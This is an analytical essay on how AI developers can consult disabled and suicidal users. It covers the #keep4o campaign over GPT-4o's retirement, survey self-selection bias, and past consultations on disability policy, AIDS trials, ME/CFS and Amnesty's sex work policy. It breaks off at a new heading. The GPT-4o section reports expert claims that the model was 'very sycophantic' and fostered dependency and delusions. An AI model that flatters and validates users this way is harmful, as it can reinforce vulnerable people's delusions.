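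The study is twenty years old and concerns American politics, but a group of suicide attempt survivors could easily do the same, for instance by spending a year trying to stop employers from asking about old hospital admissions. If a developer then asks the group about replies to users in crisis, it may hear a lot about confidentiality but nothing about users who have no phone credit to call a helpline.

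### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

A developer has much less evidence to check when a campaign has no formal members. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users found it unusually warm. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and restored it for paying users within days after protests under the hashtag #keep4o. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

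The #keep4o movement based much of its case on disability. Its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) described GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" that neurodivergent people rely on in an often inaccessible world, and called it insulting to treat that support as addiction or delusion. The movement demanded an apology, renewed access, and the release of the model's weights, the numbers that would let others run it.

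The case for this view is strong. An autistic woman who has spent a year learning how one model responds may depend on its predictability, and a replacement may be useless to her even if it scores higher on every benchmark. If a manufacturer withdrew a communication aid on two weeks' notice, few people would tell its users that they had become too attached to it. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

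OpenAI (2026) gave different reasons for the retirement. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that dropping old models let it improve the ones most people use. The announcement did not present the retirement as a safety measure, but officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because they found it hard to contain its potential for harm, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, republished from the *Journal*.

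Doctors had linked GPT-4o to cases of psychotic delusion. Munmun De Choudhury, a computing professor on OpenAI's well-being council, called the model "very sycophantic" and said that it kept many people "glued to it". HMP Global's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o* lists emotional dependency, excessive validation and a blurred boundary with therapy among experts' concerns. But in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson said that some neurodivergent or isolated users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also expected some users to grieve for the model as they would for a friend.

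These positions are compatible, because a model that agrees warmly with almost everything may steady one person and reinforce another's delusion. A developer would therefore want to know how many users respond in each way.

### What does 0.1% mean?

OpenAI did not publish the number of people behind its percentage. Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* gives a figure of about 800,000, based on 800 million weekly users.

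The campaign reasonably objected that most of ChatGPT's users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o at all. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Even paying users had to select the model from a submenu for each new chat, and a daily count misses anyone who used it only on bad days.

Still, 2% is a small share, and OpenAI has to pay for every model it keeps running. The figure is a reasonable guide to how popular GPT-4o was, but not to how much its remaining users would lose, since an aid that very few people need may matter enormously to them.

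### Thousands of posts, far fewer people

More than 20,000 people signed the campaign's petitions. Wu also collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, but they came from 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts each. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from only 381 accounts in the first days of the protest and warned that they might not reflect users who kept quiet.

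A developer can also use the posts to make a rough comparison between the campaign's official case and its supporters' own reasons. Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sort the posts by theme. Among the 22,879 that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 31% the way it talked. Accessibility was one of several topics in a category on public values and ethics, which covered 25%. A disabled user might well give a relationship as her reason, so the figures do not show that disability mattered little. But the campaign may have led with its most persuasive argument instead of its supporters' most common one.

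The campaign's use of research is easier to check. Its press release presents Lai's study as proof that losing GPT-4o triggers a neurological form of bereavement. Lai studied posts on X rather than brain activity, and described the statistical results as associations rather than effects. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, disputes the common complaint that the newer models lack empathy. Users may still find the new models colder, but a developer should treat that as a report of their experience, not a measurement of the software.

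### The campaign's survey

Duchesne and Xu (2025), two of the campaign's supporters, tried to measure how much disabled users depended on GPT-4o. For their *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, they advertised a questionnaire under #keep4o and on a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and kept 645 responses from ten days in December. Of the 362 GPT-4o users who reported a disability or health condition, 236 (65%) called the model a significant or essential accessibility aid. Among current users with such conditions who had tried to replace it for their accessibility needs, 95% had not found an adequate alternative.

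Duchesne and Xu disclosed far more about their survey than OpenAI did about its 0.1% figure. They said that they both belonged to the campaign and used GPT-4o as an aid themselves. They also published their questions and code, and warned that a self-selected sample like theirs does not describe the average ChatGPT user.

The campaign left out these warnings when it used the results. Its press release claimed that "47% of surveyed users" reported that their therapists viewed the model positively. This figure comes from a follow-up that Duchesne and Xu sent four days after OpenAI announced the retirement, and only to disabled people who had already said they used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. Half of them (110 people) replied, and 75 answered the question about therapists, so the 47% is about 35 people describing their therapists' views.

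The campaign also repeated Duchesne and Xu's comparison between GPT-4o and antidepressants, which does not hold up. In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive the drug or a placebo, then compare the two groups. Duchesne and Xu instead asked users to rate how they had been doing before GPT-4o and while they had stable access to it. Users who relied on the model more reported more improvement, and reliance statistically accounted for 8.4% of the variation in reported improvement. But someone who loves GPT-4o could easily report both high reliance and high improvement, whatever it had done for her.

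### How self-selection could produce 65%

Suppose 10,000 disabled people use GPT-4o and 1,000 of them (10%) depend on it. If 236 of the dependent users (23.6%) and 126 of the other 9,000 (1.4%) fill in the survey, 236 of the 362 respondents will be dependent on the model. The survey result will be 65% instead of 10%, even if nobody lies or makes a mistake.

For this to happen, dependent users have to be about 17 times as likely to respond as the others. The general formula compares the odds in the survey with the odds in the population:

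k = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

Here s is the share among respondents, p is the true share, and k is how many times as likely a dependent user is to respond. With s = 236/362 and p = 0.10, k comes to 16.9. Other true shares would need other ratios:

| True share of disabled GPT-4o users who depend on it | How many times as likely they must be to respond |
|---|---|
| 1% | 185 |
| 5% | 36 |
| 10% | 17 |
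| 25% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 65% | 1 |

Two smaller differences could multiply to produce a ratio as large as 17. Dependent users might have been five times as likely to see the survey, because they followed the hashtag, and then a little over three times as likely to complete it. For example, a disabled man who used GPT-4o for recipes and hardly noticed when he moved to GPT-5 would have had no reason to read a complaints forum in December.

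The usual formula gives the 65% a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, but it assumes a random sample. A hundred times as many responses from the same two places would shrink the calculated margin to half a point, but the figure could still be badly wrong.

The true share might be 10% or 40%, or it might really be 65%. The survey results are consistent with all three.

Unless a great many respondents lied, the survey shows that a couple of hundred disabled people considered GPT-4o an important aid, and that many of them expected serious harm from losing it. That is enough reason for a developer to give longer notice, help people move their saved instructions, and try out the next model with some of them, whether there are 500 such users or 50,000. Of the 78 autistic respondents who answered questions about autism, 87% said they could communicate with GPT-4o naturally,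 without "translating", a quality a developer could try to preserve in later models.

The numbers matter more when the company has to weigh these users against people the model harms. The survey is poor evidence about that harm, because a man whose chatbot is encouraging a delusion may sincerely report that it helps him. On the other side, the Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most involve GPT-4o. These cases show that the harm is real, but people who had no trouble with the model have little reason to contact the group. A company that rejects the campaign's 65% should not use the 300 cases to measure how common the harm is either.

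### Asking users at random

OpenAI could have found out how many people depended on GPT-4o much more easily than the campaign could, because it knew which accounts had chosen the model. It could have picked several thousand of them at random and asked the users whether they had a disability, what they used the model for, and how they had got on with the newer ones. If 1,000 disabled users replied and the true share who depended on the model was 10%, the sampling error would usually be no more than about two percentage points.

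Some people would ignore the invitation, so there would still be some self-selection, though less of it. If 40% of the dependent users replied and 20% of the others did, a true share of 10% would show up as 18%, which is still much closer than 65%. The company could reduce the error by paying a random sample of non-respondents to answer, then checking whether they differed from the people who had already replied. It should also give the survey a neutral title. Duchesne and Xu sometimes advertised theirs as an "accessibility impacts survey", which would mostly have attracted people who had felt such impacts.

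A written questionnaire leaves out people who cannot read easily. DART makes this point about autistic people with intellectual disabilities, who might well have given Kenny and colleagues different answers. A developer could offer a spoken version, or an interview with a supporter present, and should report how many people used each option.

Suicidal adults are much harder to sample. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, so a random sample of 10,000 weekly users would include about 15 of them. The company could instead invite users whom its classifiers had flagged, but an email revealing this could frighten the recipient, and her partner might read it first. An independent polling organisation could more safely ask a large random sample of adults, anonymously, whether they had ever discussed suicidal thoughts with a chatbot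 and what they had wanted it to do. This would be slow and expensive, but it would also reach people who had stopped using chatbots.

It helps to recruit people before a dispute begins, as the Dutch register did, because a panel formed during a protest will consist mostly of protesters. The register's choice of words shows that early recruitment is not enough by itself. A developer could also recruit through clinics, peer groups and random invitations, and publish the answers from each route separately. If the answers from all three are similar, bias in any one route matters less.

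A developer can also use survey results to test its advisers. Before the survey, each charity, clinician and self-advocacy group could write down what percentage of suicidal adults it thinks would accept a given measure, such as an alert to a chosen contact. A group that comes close on most questions evidently knows its constituency well. One that is off by thirty points may still have a good argument, but it should stop claiming that its members obviously agree.

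### Members, boards and agendas

An organisation's records are cheaper to examine than its constituency's opinions. Besides asking about funding, which can create conflicts of interest, a developer could ask:

- how many members have the condition, and how many of them voted for the current board;
- whether members had a chance to change the advice before the organisation gave it;
- how the members compare with the whole constituency in age, income and severity of illness;
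- which issues took up most of the staff's time last year.

The question about staff time comes from Strolovitch's findings. An organisation's timesheets will show whose problems it has worked on, though its website may describe its constituency very broadly. Strolovitch also found groups that deliberately correct the bias. They reserve places on the agenda for disadvantaged members' issues, bring those members onto the staff and board, and keep close ties with local groups that know those members. A developer can ask for evidence of each practice.

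A hashtag campaign has no board or voting members, so nobody can say which of its supporters have agreed to a proposal. This became a practical problem in October 2026, when a supporter called BlueBeba published a new plan. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), BlueBeba asked OpenAI only to release the retired model's weights, without its training data or methods, and accepted that the company need not keep running it. OpenAI might be tempted to negotiate over this more modest request. But when Duchesne and Xu asked people who were then using GPT-4o what would meet their long-term needs, only 9% chose an open release alone. Nearly all the others wanted a binding commitment to keep the model available, with or without a release. Opinions may have changed once the model was gone, so someone would have to ask again before treating BlueBeba's plan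 as the campaign's.

Good records do not guarantee that an organisation's views are typical. In the Dutch study, age, gender, education, IQ and autistic traits together explained only about 6% of the variation in which term people preferred. A group could match the autistic population on all five and still hold unusual opinions, because people may join for reasons these factors don't capture, such as a bad experience in hospital or a friend who is an activist. Pollsters who adjust their results for age and education have the same problem.

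### People who disagree

A spokesperson who knows her group well can usually name members who disagree with her and explain their reasons in terms they would accept. The developer should talk to the people she names, and should be suspicious if she says no one disagrees.

For GPT-4o, that would have meant finding disabled users who had moved to a newer model without difficulty, and others who thought GPT-4o had made them worse. Duchesne and Xu surveyed 129 people who had left ChatGPT, but recruited them through the same hashtag and forum. Of these 129, 97% gave OpenAI's switching of sensitive conversations to another model as a reason for leaving. People who had simply lost interest in GPT-4o were unlikely to see the survey.

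A developer should also ask people which options they dislike, as well as which they prefer. Buijsman and colleagues describe an Australian study in which 38% of autistic adults ranked "autistic" as their favourite term, more than chose any other, while 28% ranked it last. A developer that had asked only for favourites would have adopted a word that more than a quarter of the group liked least. For the crisis reply, it should ask people which response they would choose and which would make them close the app.

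### What usage data can add, and what it costs

In December 2025, the campaign's survey respondents were predicting how they would cope without GPT-4o. OpenAI could check those predictions against its own usage data by counting how many regular GPT-4o users moved to a newer model after 13 February, how many wrote much less, and how many cancelled. If nearly all of them carried on as before, the gloomier predictions were probably wrong for most people, though a few could still have suffered badly.

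Usage data cannot show whether anyone was better off. A woman who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day may be managing a disability or avoiding her friends, and the logs could look the same either way. Duchesne and Xu fairly criticise two studies of ChatGPT use, by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for not measuring how people were doing before they began using AI. Without that baseline, researchers cannot tell a user who has stopped improving from one whom the chatbot is keeping well.

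To identify disabled or suicidal users in its logs, the company would also have to infer their condition from private conversations. Some of its guesses would be wrong, and correct ones could still do harm if a leak or a court order revealed them to an employer or a former husband. People objected when Samaritans used Radar to analyse their distress without asking them, even though the purpose was good. Users who suspect the company is doing this may also stop mentioning their condition, which would make the data worse.

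The company can learn much of what it needs by asking people who answer a random survey whether it may add a few facts from their accounts to their answers, such as how often they used GPT-4o and whether they switched. An outside researcher could hold the combined records, publish results only for large groups, and delete the link to each account afterwards. Those who agree will be somewhat self-selected too, but the company can compare how often they and other users use ChatGPT without reading any conversations.

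## What did past consultations get right and wrong?

A developer consulting a group has to find out what its members want, and also choose when to ask, what to show them and how much power to give them. Governments, medical bodies and campaigners have made these choices before, with very different results.

The British government published a National Disability Strategy in 2021 after a survey that drew about 14,000 responses. American AIDS activists began demanding a say in 1983 and eventually became voting members of the committees that oversaw drug trials. In England, patients helped rewrite the medical guideline on ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). Amnesty International, a human rights organisation that its members govern, decided to campaign for the decriminalisation of sex work. Some groups from the sex trade welcomed the decision, while others were appalled.

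| | UK disability strategy | US AIDS drug trials | ME/CFS guideline | Amnesty's sex work policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Big charities regularly, self-advocacy groups briefly, the public by survey | Activists, after years of protest | Clinicians, patients and carers on one committee | Amnesty's national sections, sex workers' groups, survivors' groups and others |
| Stage | Before and during drafting | At first after trials had begun, later during their design | From the start to the final text | Before and after a first draft |
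| Draft | None in the survey | Plans for trials | Full draft, open to comment for six weeks | A draft that leaked in 2014 |
| Power | Advice only | Votes on committees | Full membership for patients | Votes for Amnesty's delegates only |
| What changed | Officials noticed gaps; effect on the final text unclear | Wider entry to trials, earlier access to drugs | The guideline body stopped recommending graded exercise | Amnesty backed decriminalisation |
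| Who rejected the result | Self-advocacy groups | Some activists outside the committees | Several medical royal colleges | Some anti-trafficking and survivors' groups |

### Who got a meeting about the disability strategy

The Disability Unit, a team in the Cabinet Office, coordinated the British strategy. According to the appeal judge Laing (2023), in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others*, the unit sent its main policy themes to the Disability Charities Consortium in January 2020, and the two then met 12 times by May 2021. The consortium listed ten members, including Scope, Mencap and Mind (Disability Charities Consortium, 2021). Another member, Disability Rights UK, also belonged to the self-advocacy groups' forum, so the two bodies' memberships overlapped a little.

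The government's forum for self-advocacy groups met four times. Inclusion London, which supports more than 70 such groups, told a parliamentary committee in July 2022 that officials took no minutes, sent nothing in writing about the strategy, and said the strategy would not cover independent living or financial support when members raised them. Officials then cancelled two meetings and never revived the forum. The Disability Unit had also set up regional networks to hear from disabled people, but only two of the chairs came from self-advocacy groups. Inclusion London was not neutral, because it wanted the access that the charities had, but the court's count of meetings supports its main complaint.

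The public survey opened in January 2021 with 113 questions, mostly multiple choice, and four boxes for comments. People with learning disabilities could not fill in the simplified version online, so they had to print and post it during a national lockdown. When ministers published the strategy that July, they called the whole effort "the biggest listening exercise with disabled people in recent history".

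The government's consultation on its strategy for disabled people was weak because respondents picked themselves and nobody told them what the government was thinking of doing. LabourList's *The new strategy for disabled people is a long way off* (2021) objected that fewer than 0.1% of disabled people had responded. That objection is weak, because 14,000 people would be plenty if the government had picked them at random.

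Self-advocacy groups had asked ministers to postpone the National Disability Strategy, and they rejected it when it appeared. In Disability Rights UK's *Disabled Peoples Organisations Forum reject new ‘tick box’ National Disability Strategy*, they also complained that the big charities claimed to speak for disabled people without representing them. The charities had better access, but they did not approve of the strategy either. Scope's *Reaction to today's release of the National Disability Strategy* welcomed the aim but criticised the lack of money and the lack of a plan to close the employment gap.

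### The four Gunning principles

Four disability campaigners took the government to court, relying on the Gunning principles, the English courts' test of a fair consultation. The name comes from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. Parents there had about ten days to respond to a brief document that barely covered the costs. Their barrister, Stephen Sedley, argued that a public body that consults must:

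- do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage;
- give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond;
- allow adequate time;
- take the responses conscientiously into account when it decides.

The Supreme Court endorsed all four in 2014, but they do not oblige a public body to consult. That duty has to come from a statute, a promise or established practice, or because not consulting would be conspicuously unfair.

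In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the disability survey had broken the second principle. Officials had called the survey part of a consultation and told people their views would shape the strategy. But respondents did not know what the government was proposing, so they could not give an informed response. Ministers paused 14 commitments to comply with the ruling.

The Court of Appeal reversed the disability strategy ruling in July 2023. Laing, one of the judges, held that using the word "consultation" does not in itself make the legal principles of consultation apply. They apply only when a public body has in mind a specific decision that is likely to affect a particular person or group directly, and when its plan is firm enough to explain. The survey's respondents had not received details of the strategy because there were none to give. David Bean, another judge, added that courts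 should not be awarding "marks out of ten for the design of a survey". Doug Paulley, one of the campaigners, told the BBC that they had "lost on a technicality" (BBC's *Appeal court overturns disability strategy ruling*).

The reversal makes sense. Self-advocacy groups usually complain that officials ask them too late, and if governments had to write detailed proposals before asking anyone, they would ask even later. Even the campaigners' barrister accepted that a one-page form inviting disabled people to suggest three improvements would not count as a consultation.

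But the ruling also gives governments a reason to be vague, because they cannot lose a case for explaining a proposal badly if they never show people one. Officials were already planning the "next draft" of the strategy by 25 March 2021, a month before the survey closed. In May they discussed a draft with the charities' leaders and the chairs of the regional networks, while the survey's respondents had to wait for the finished document. In December 2023 The Independent reported that self-advocacy groups had told MPs they had "no meaningful input".

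### What a company can claim if it shows no draft

These principles bind public bodies, so OpenAI could ignore them when it writes its *Model Spec*, but they are still a good guide to what a company can honestly claim. Asking users what helps them when they are in distress is a worthwhile way to gather information. The company can then say that it asked users, but not that they supported the policy it later wrote.

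The barrister Lewis (2023), in *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations*, advises lawyers to ask first whether a public body is proposing a specific decision that directly affects the people it has approached. A rule that adults who mention suicide cannot switch off a helpline message would easily pass that test. To follow the Gunning principles, an AI company would publish the wording before building the feature and explain why nobody can switch the message off, including any legal reasons. It would then give people time to reply and consider their replies.

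The appeal judges left open whether the principles cover a consultation that a public body holds voluntarily. Bean doubted that they do, but his two colleagues found it hard to see why they would not if the body had a suitable decision in mind. So the reversal is little help to a company that already has a draft and keeps it private.

### What can still go wrong with a draft

In *Clifford v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the High Court ruled a 2023 government consultation unlawful (Calver, 2025). The Department for Work and Pensions had proposed tightening its test of whether disabled claimants can work. It didn't make clear that some of them stood to lose £390 a month, and the simplified version of the consultation didn't give the savings as a reason for the change. The department also gave people less than eight weeks to reply, while another disability consultation was running.

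The department had argued that none of the responses suggested a misunderstanding. Calver pointed out that someone who wrongly believes a change will help her may see no need to respond, so nobody will know she was misled. AI companies could easily make the same mistake. If a company announces "extra support" for users in distress and mentions alerts to relatives only in the small print, it will get few objections and may take that as consent.

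The government did better with its Disability Action Plan that year, publishing a draft and allowing 12 weeks for responses. The Cabinet Office's *Consultation on the Disability Action Plan 2023 to 2024* (2024) reports 1,331 responses, about a tenth as many as the survey had drawn. Most respondents supported the proposals, and 87% strongly agreed that emergency planning should do more to include disabled people. But many also wrote that the plan neglected the cost of living, which worried them more than playgrounds or guide dogs, so their support for the proposals didn't mean the plan had the right priorities.

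One way to avoid this is to ask open questions first and show a draft later. The Timms Review of personal independence payment, a benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability, did both in 2026. Its open call for evidence drew 38,000 responses, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *The Timms Review* (2026). After publishing draft recommendations in September, the review team tested them in workshops with over 200 people and in meetings with more than 40 organisations.

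Tracey Lazard, who runs Inclusion London, called the Timms Review "the closest the government has come to coproduction with disabled people" in Disability News Service's *Disabled people’s organisations warn Timms Review ‘is hiding PIP cuts’* (2026), but Disability Rights UK said in the same article that the review's report was hiding cuts. Both could be right, because the review only makes proposals and the government will decide what to do with them. A company would invite the same suspicion if it consulted its users well and then let another department rewrite the result.

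### How AIDS activists got a vote

At a health conference in Denver in 1983, a small group calling itself the Advisory Committee of People with AIDS wrote a statement that became known as the Denver Principles. The statement (Advisory Committee of People with AIDS, 1983) rejected the word "victims". The group wanted people with AIDS to choose their own representatives, sit on the boards of organisations that served them, and be involved "at every level of decision-making". Nobody had elected the group, yet its members accepted duties on behalf of all people with AIDS, such as telling potential partners about their health.

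AIDS activists targeted drug trials because many gave some patients a placebo and excluded anyone who was taking other medicines. Some participants responded by sharing their pills or having them analysed to find out whether they were real. Researchers could not get reliable results without participants' cooperation, which gave activists power that few patients' groups have. Activists also protested publicly, and in October 1988 members of the group ACT UP besieged the headquarters of the FDA.

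AIDS activists got meetings by protesting, but they also had to persuade scientists. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) identifies four ways they did this. They learned the language of virology and statistics. They established themselves as the political representatives of people with AIDS. They combined moral and scientific arguments, for instance that admitting more women and drug users to trials was fairer and would also produce results that applied to more patients. And they took sides in existing debates among researchers, such as whether a trial should use carefully selected patients or the more varied mix that doctors treat.

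By the early 1990s, activists were full voting members of the committees at the National Institutes of Health that oversaw the development of AIDS drugs. Researchers had loosened some of the entry rules, and the authorities had given patients who could not join a trial a way to get certain promising drugs before approval. Issues in Science and Technology's *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's later book, describes the conflicts over AIDS drugs as having "fundamentally transformed how the FDA operates". Drug companies and the Reagan administration had also wanted faster approvals, so activists were not the only cause.

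### When lay experts grow apart from everyone else

The activists who won these seats were not typical of people with AIDS. Epstein writes that white, middle-class men dominated the gay communities the movement drew on, and that those communities included many doctors, scientists and other professionals. This helps explain why the activists learned the science so quickly. A heroin user with AIDS in the Bronx would have had much more trouble getting a seat.

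Epstein also found that learning the science separated these lay experts from other activists. They spent their days with researchers and began to see more merit in conventional trials, while activists outside the committees suspected them of changing sides. In 1992 many of the New York treatment specialists left ACT UP and formed the Treatment Action Group. Two years later it urged the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, a new type of AIDS drug, without a larger trial. This infuriated other activists, who had fought for years to get drugs approved sooner.

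Some women in ACT UP had earlier wanted to stop a trial of the drug AZT in pregnant women, arguing that the researchers cared about the babies and neglected the mothers. The trial went ahead, and in 1994 the researchers reported that the drug had cut the share of babies infected with HIV from about 25% to 8%. This result is a very strong argument for having run the trial, but it does not resolve the complaint that women with HIV had had too little say in how researchers studied them.

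The same could happen to a suicide attempt survivor who advises an AI company for several years. She will learn why a classifier makes mistakes and what the lawyers worry about, which will make her advice more useful. She may also start to find the company's reasons more convincing than her old friends do. Fixed terms would help, though each replacement would have to learn the technical details from scratch. The company could instead keep her and regularly show her advice to people who have never been to its meetings.

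### The ME/CFS guideline

People with ME/CFS have a deep exhaustion that typically gets worse after even modest effort. In 2007 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity in planned steps. Many patients said the exercise had made them much worse.

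The evidence was mixed. PACE, a British trial with 641 patients, reported in 2011 that both treatments moderately reduced fatigue and were safe. Critics objected that the patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own improvement, so hope or politeness could have affected the scores. In a 2019 survey that Oxford Brookes University carried out for patients' charities, about two thirds of those who had tried graded exercise said their physical health had got worse. The survey's respondents were self-selected and may not have been representative, but the trial also left out anyone too ill to travel to a clinic.

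NICE first proposed leaving the guideline unchanged, then agreed in 2017 to rewrite it after patients' groups objected. It put patients and carers on the committee with the same standing as the clinicians. The committee published a full draft in November 2020, and NICE later published the comments it received, with a reply to each. The draft dropped graded exercise and kept cognitive behavioural therapy only to help patients cope with the illness. NICE's reviewers had rated the quality of the trial evidence for both treatments low or very low.

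The process then nearly collapsed. In early August 2021 *The BMJ* reported that four committee members had stood down. On 17 August, the day before the guideline was due, NICE paused publication because some professional bodies would not support it. Patients' groups were outraged that doctors who had lost the argument during the process seemed to be getting a veto after it closed. NICE could reply that a guideline does not help patients if clinicians refuse to follow it. It held a meeting with both sides in October and published the guideline at the end of the month with its main recommendations intact.

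Several royal colleges, including those of physicians and psychiatrists, objected at once. They said that NICE had defined graded exercise as a programme of fixed increases, which good clinics did not offer, and that patients might lose a treatment that helped them. In 2023 Peter White, who had led the PACE trial, and many colleagues alleged eight anomalies in how NICE had handled the evidence. Members of the guideline team published a rebuttal.

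NICE followed a better procedure than the British government had for its disability strategy. Patients helped to make the decision, everyone could read the draft, and critics got written answers. But NICE found out too late that it depended on professional bodies that had not accepted the result. In an AI company, the legal department or the engineers who run the classifiers might play the same role. If either group can stop a safeguard the week before launch, the company should get that group's objections in writing while users and charities can still answer them.

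It is harder to tell whether having patients on the committee changed the recommendations. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had removed its recommendation of the two treatments in 2017 without a committee that included patients. NICE's reviewers might have marked down the trials even if no patients had been on the committee.

### Who speaks for people who sell sex?

In August 2015, delegates from Amnesty's national sections met in Dublin and voted to support decriminalising all aspects of consensual paid sex between adults, including buying it. Amnesty published the final policy in May 2016. It still regarded trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children as crimes.

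Amnesty says it spent two years consulting sex workers' groups, survivors of prostitution, feminists, anti-trafficking bodies and many others. Its critics thought it had made up its mind early, because a draft favouring decriminalisation had leaked in January 2014. Amnesty did not publish its full research on Argentina, Hong Kong, Norway and Papua New Guinea until it released the final policy, nine months after the vote.

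The Global Network of Sex Work Projects, an alliance of sex workers' organisations, supported the policy. It argued that criminal laws make sex workers afraid of the police, even when they need to report a rape, and that banning the purchase of sex pushes them to meet clients in more dangerous places. Here sex workers were describing their own working lives, the kind of knowledge that self-advocacy groups say outsiders ignore.

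The Coalition Against Trafficking in Women organised an open letter against the draft, which hundreds of people signed, including several Hollywood actresses. The actresses got most of the attention, but survivors of the sex trade also opposed the policy, arguing that most people who sell sex do so because of poverty, violence or a lack of alternatives, and that decriminalising pimps and buyers would protect those who had abused them. Some added that a woman still under a pimp's control can't say freely what she thinks of him. Survivors also have lived experience of the sex trade, and they have less to fear from speaking about it.

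Neither side could settle the matter by pointing to its members. Survivors' groups attract people whom the sex trade harmed badly, while sex workers' organisations attract people who are still in it and free enough to campaign. A trafficked woman whose captors hold her passport is unlikely to belong to either. Anti-trafficking organisations also disagreed among themselves, and the Global Alliance Against Traffic in Women favoured decriminalisation.

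Even the choice of words affected who seemed to be the right people to consult. A policy about "sex workers" favoured those who regarded selling sex as work, while one about "women in prostitution" made survivors look like the obvious representatives and left out men who sell sex. Developers face a similar choice when they decide whether a safeguard is for "people in crisis", "psychiatric patients" or "users who mention suicide".

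Amnesty's delegates had a clear mandate from their own members, which most charities cannot claim. But the policy would affect hardly any of those members, so in Montanaro's terms, the people who authorised Amnesty were not the people it claimed to help. Amnesty could reasonably describe the policy as its own conclusion after listening to both sides, but not as the view of people who sell sex.

Whether the policy was right depends largely on evidence that votes and signatures could not supply. In 2018 Lucy Platt and colleagues pooled studies from several countries and found that sex workers who had experienced repressive policing had about three times the odds of suffering violence from clients or others. In 2013, however, Seo-Young Cho, Axel Dreher and Eric Neumayer studied up to 150 countries and linked legal prostitution to larger reported inflows of trafficked people. Both findings are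 correlations, and they concern different harms. Legalisation also differs from the decriminalisation that Amnesty wanted, because it usually brings special regulations for the trade.

Amnesty's effect on the law is just as unclear. Ireland made it a crime to buy sex in 2017, less than two years after the Dublin vote, while Belgium decriminalised sex work in 2022.

### Fair procedures and good decisions

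Disabled people had a fair complaint about the British strategy even if every commitment in it was sensible. By September 2023 ministers counted 47 commitments as completed and 54 as in progress, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 18th September 2023* (2023). These numbers measure how much the government had done, but not whether the survey improved any of it. A better consultation might have led to much the same commitments and caused less anger.

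Anger is not reliable evidence that a procedure was unfair. The royal colleges' side had clinicians on the NICE committee and a chance to comment on the draft, and still rejected the outcome. People who care a great deal about a decision often blame the procedure when they lose. A better test of a company's consultation is whether the losing side saw the proposal in time, got an answer to its main objection, and had somewhere to take a complaint.

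The evidence that consultation produces better decisions is weak in all four cases. Nobody knows what would have happened in the 1980s without ACT UP, and US deaths from AIDS fell steeply only after 1995, when new drug combinations arrived. The cases are also not typical. They are well known because people fought over them, and a consultation that quietly improved a policy would probably never reach a court or a newspaper.

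Some better evidence comes from medicine. In a Canadian trial published in 2014, Antoine Boivin and colleagues randomly assigned six communities to set priorities for improving local health care with or without patients. Priorities set with patients put more emphasis on access to care and support for self-care, while professionals on their own emphasised the technical management of particular diseases. Involving patients added a modest 17% to the cost. The trial did not test whether the change in priorities improved anyone's health.

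An AI company is well placed to test whether consultation improves its rules. If it planned to revise twenty rules about sensitive conversations, it could pick ten at random, show those drafts to users and self-advocacy groups early, and revise the other ten in its usual way. Some months later, it could ask users whose conversations had involved each rule whether the reply had helped, without telling the analysts which rules had gone out for consultation. Twenty rules would be too few to detect a small benefit, but several companies could pool their results.

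## How can competing claims be combined into one safeguard?

A company that consults widely will usually get several answers but has only one default to set, so it needs a rule for combining the answers. That rule can matter as much as the choice of whom to consult, because the same votes can approve a safeguard under one rule and reject it under another.

### Six decision rules

The company can take advice and decide for itself, as OpenAI does with its advisory council. A small group can do well this way, because one good argument may persuade a manager who would ignore a vote. The group can also lose without finding out why.

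In a pooled vote, the company counts everyone's votes together and adopts any proposal that reaches a set share. Each voter has equal power, so a small group nearly always loses when it disagrees with a large one. The company also decides how many people to recruit from each group, which can determine the result.

Giving the people a safeguard affects most extra weight or the last word protects a minority well if everyone accepts that the minority is the most affected group. People may not accept this for alerts, because an alert affects the suicidal user but also the sister who receives it at two in the morning and the children who could lose their mother.

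If each group has a veto, safeguards can be added or removed only when all the groups agree. A minority can therefore block a new safeguard but cannot remove an existing one on its own.

The company could hand the decision to a randomly selected panel, like a jury. Starting in 2016, 99 randomly selected Irish citizens spent months hearing evidence on abortion and other subjects. They recommended liberalising the abortion law, and voters approved the change in 2018. Panel members don't have to please an organisation, and they have time to change their minds. But a small panel can easily include nobody from a small group. If 5% of adults had suicidal thoughts in the past year, a random panel of 12 would have a 54% chance of including none of them. The organisers could reserve seats for such groups, but they would then have to decide which groups qualify.

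Or the company can set a default that each user may change. Members of a minority can then choose differently without having to win a vote.

### Delphi studies with separate panels

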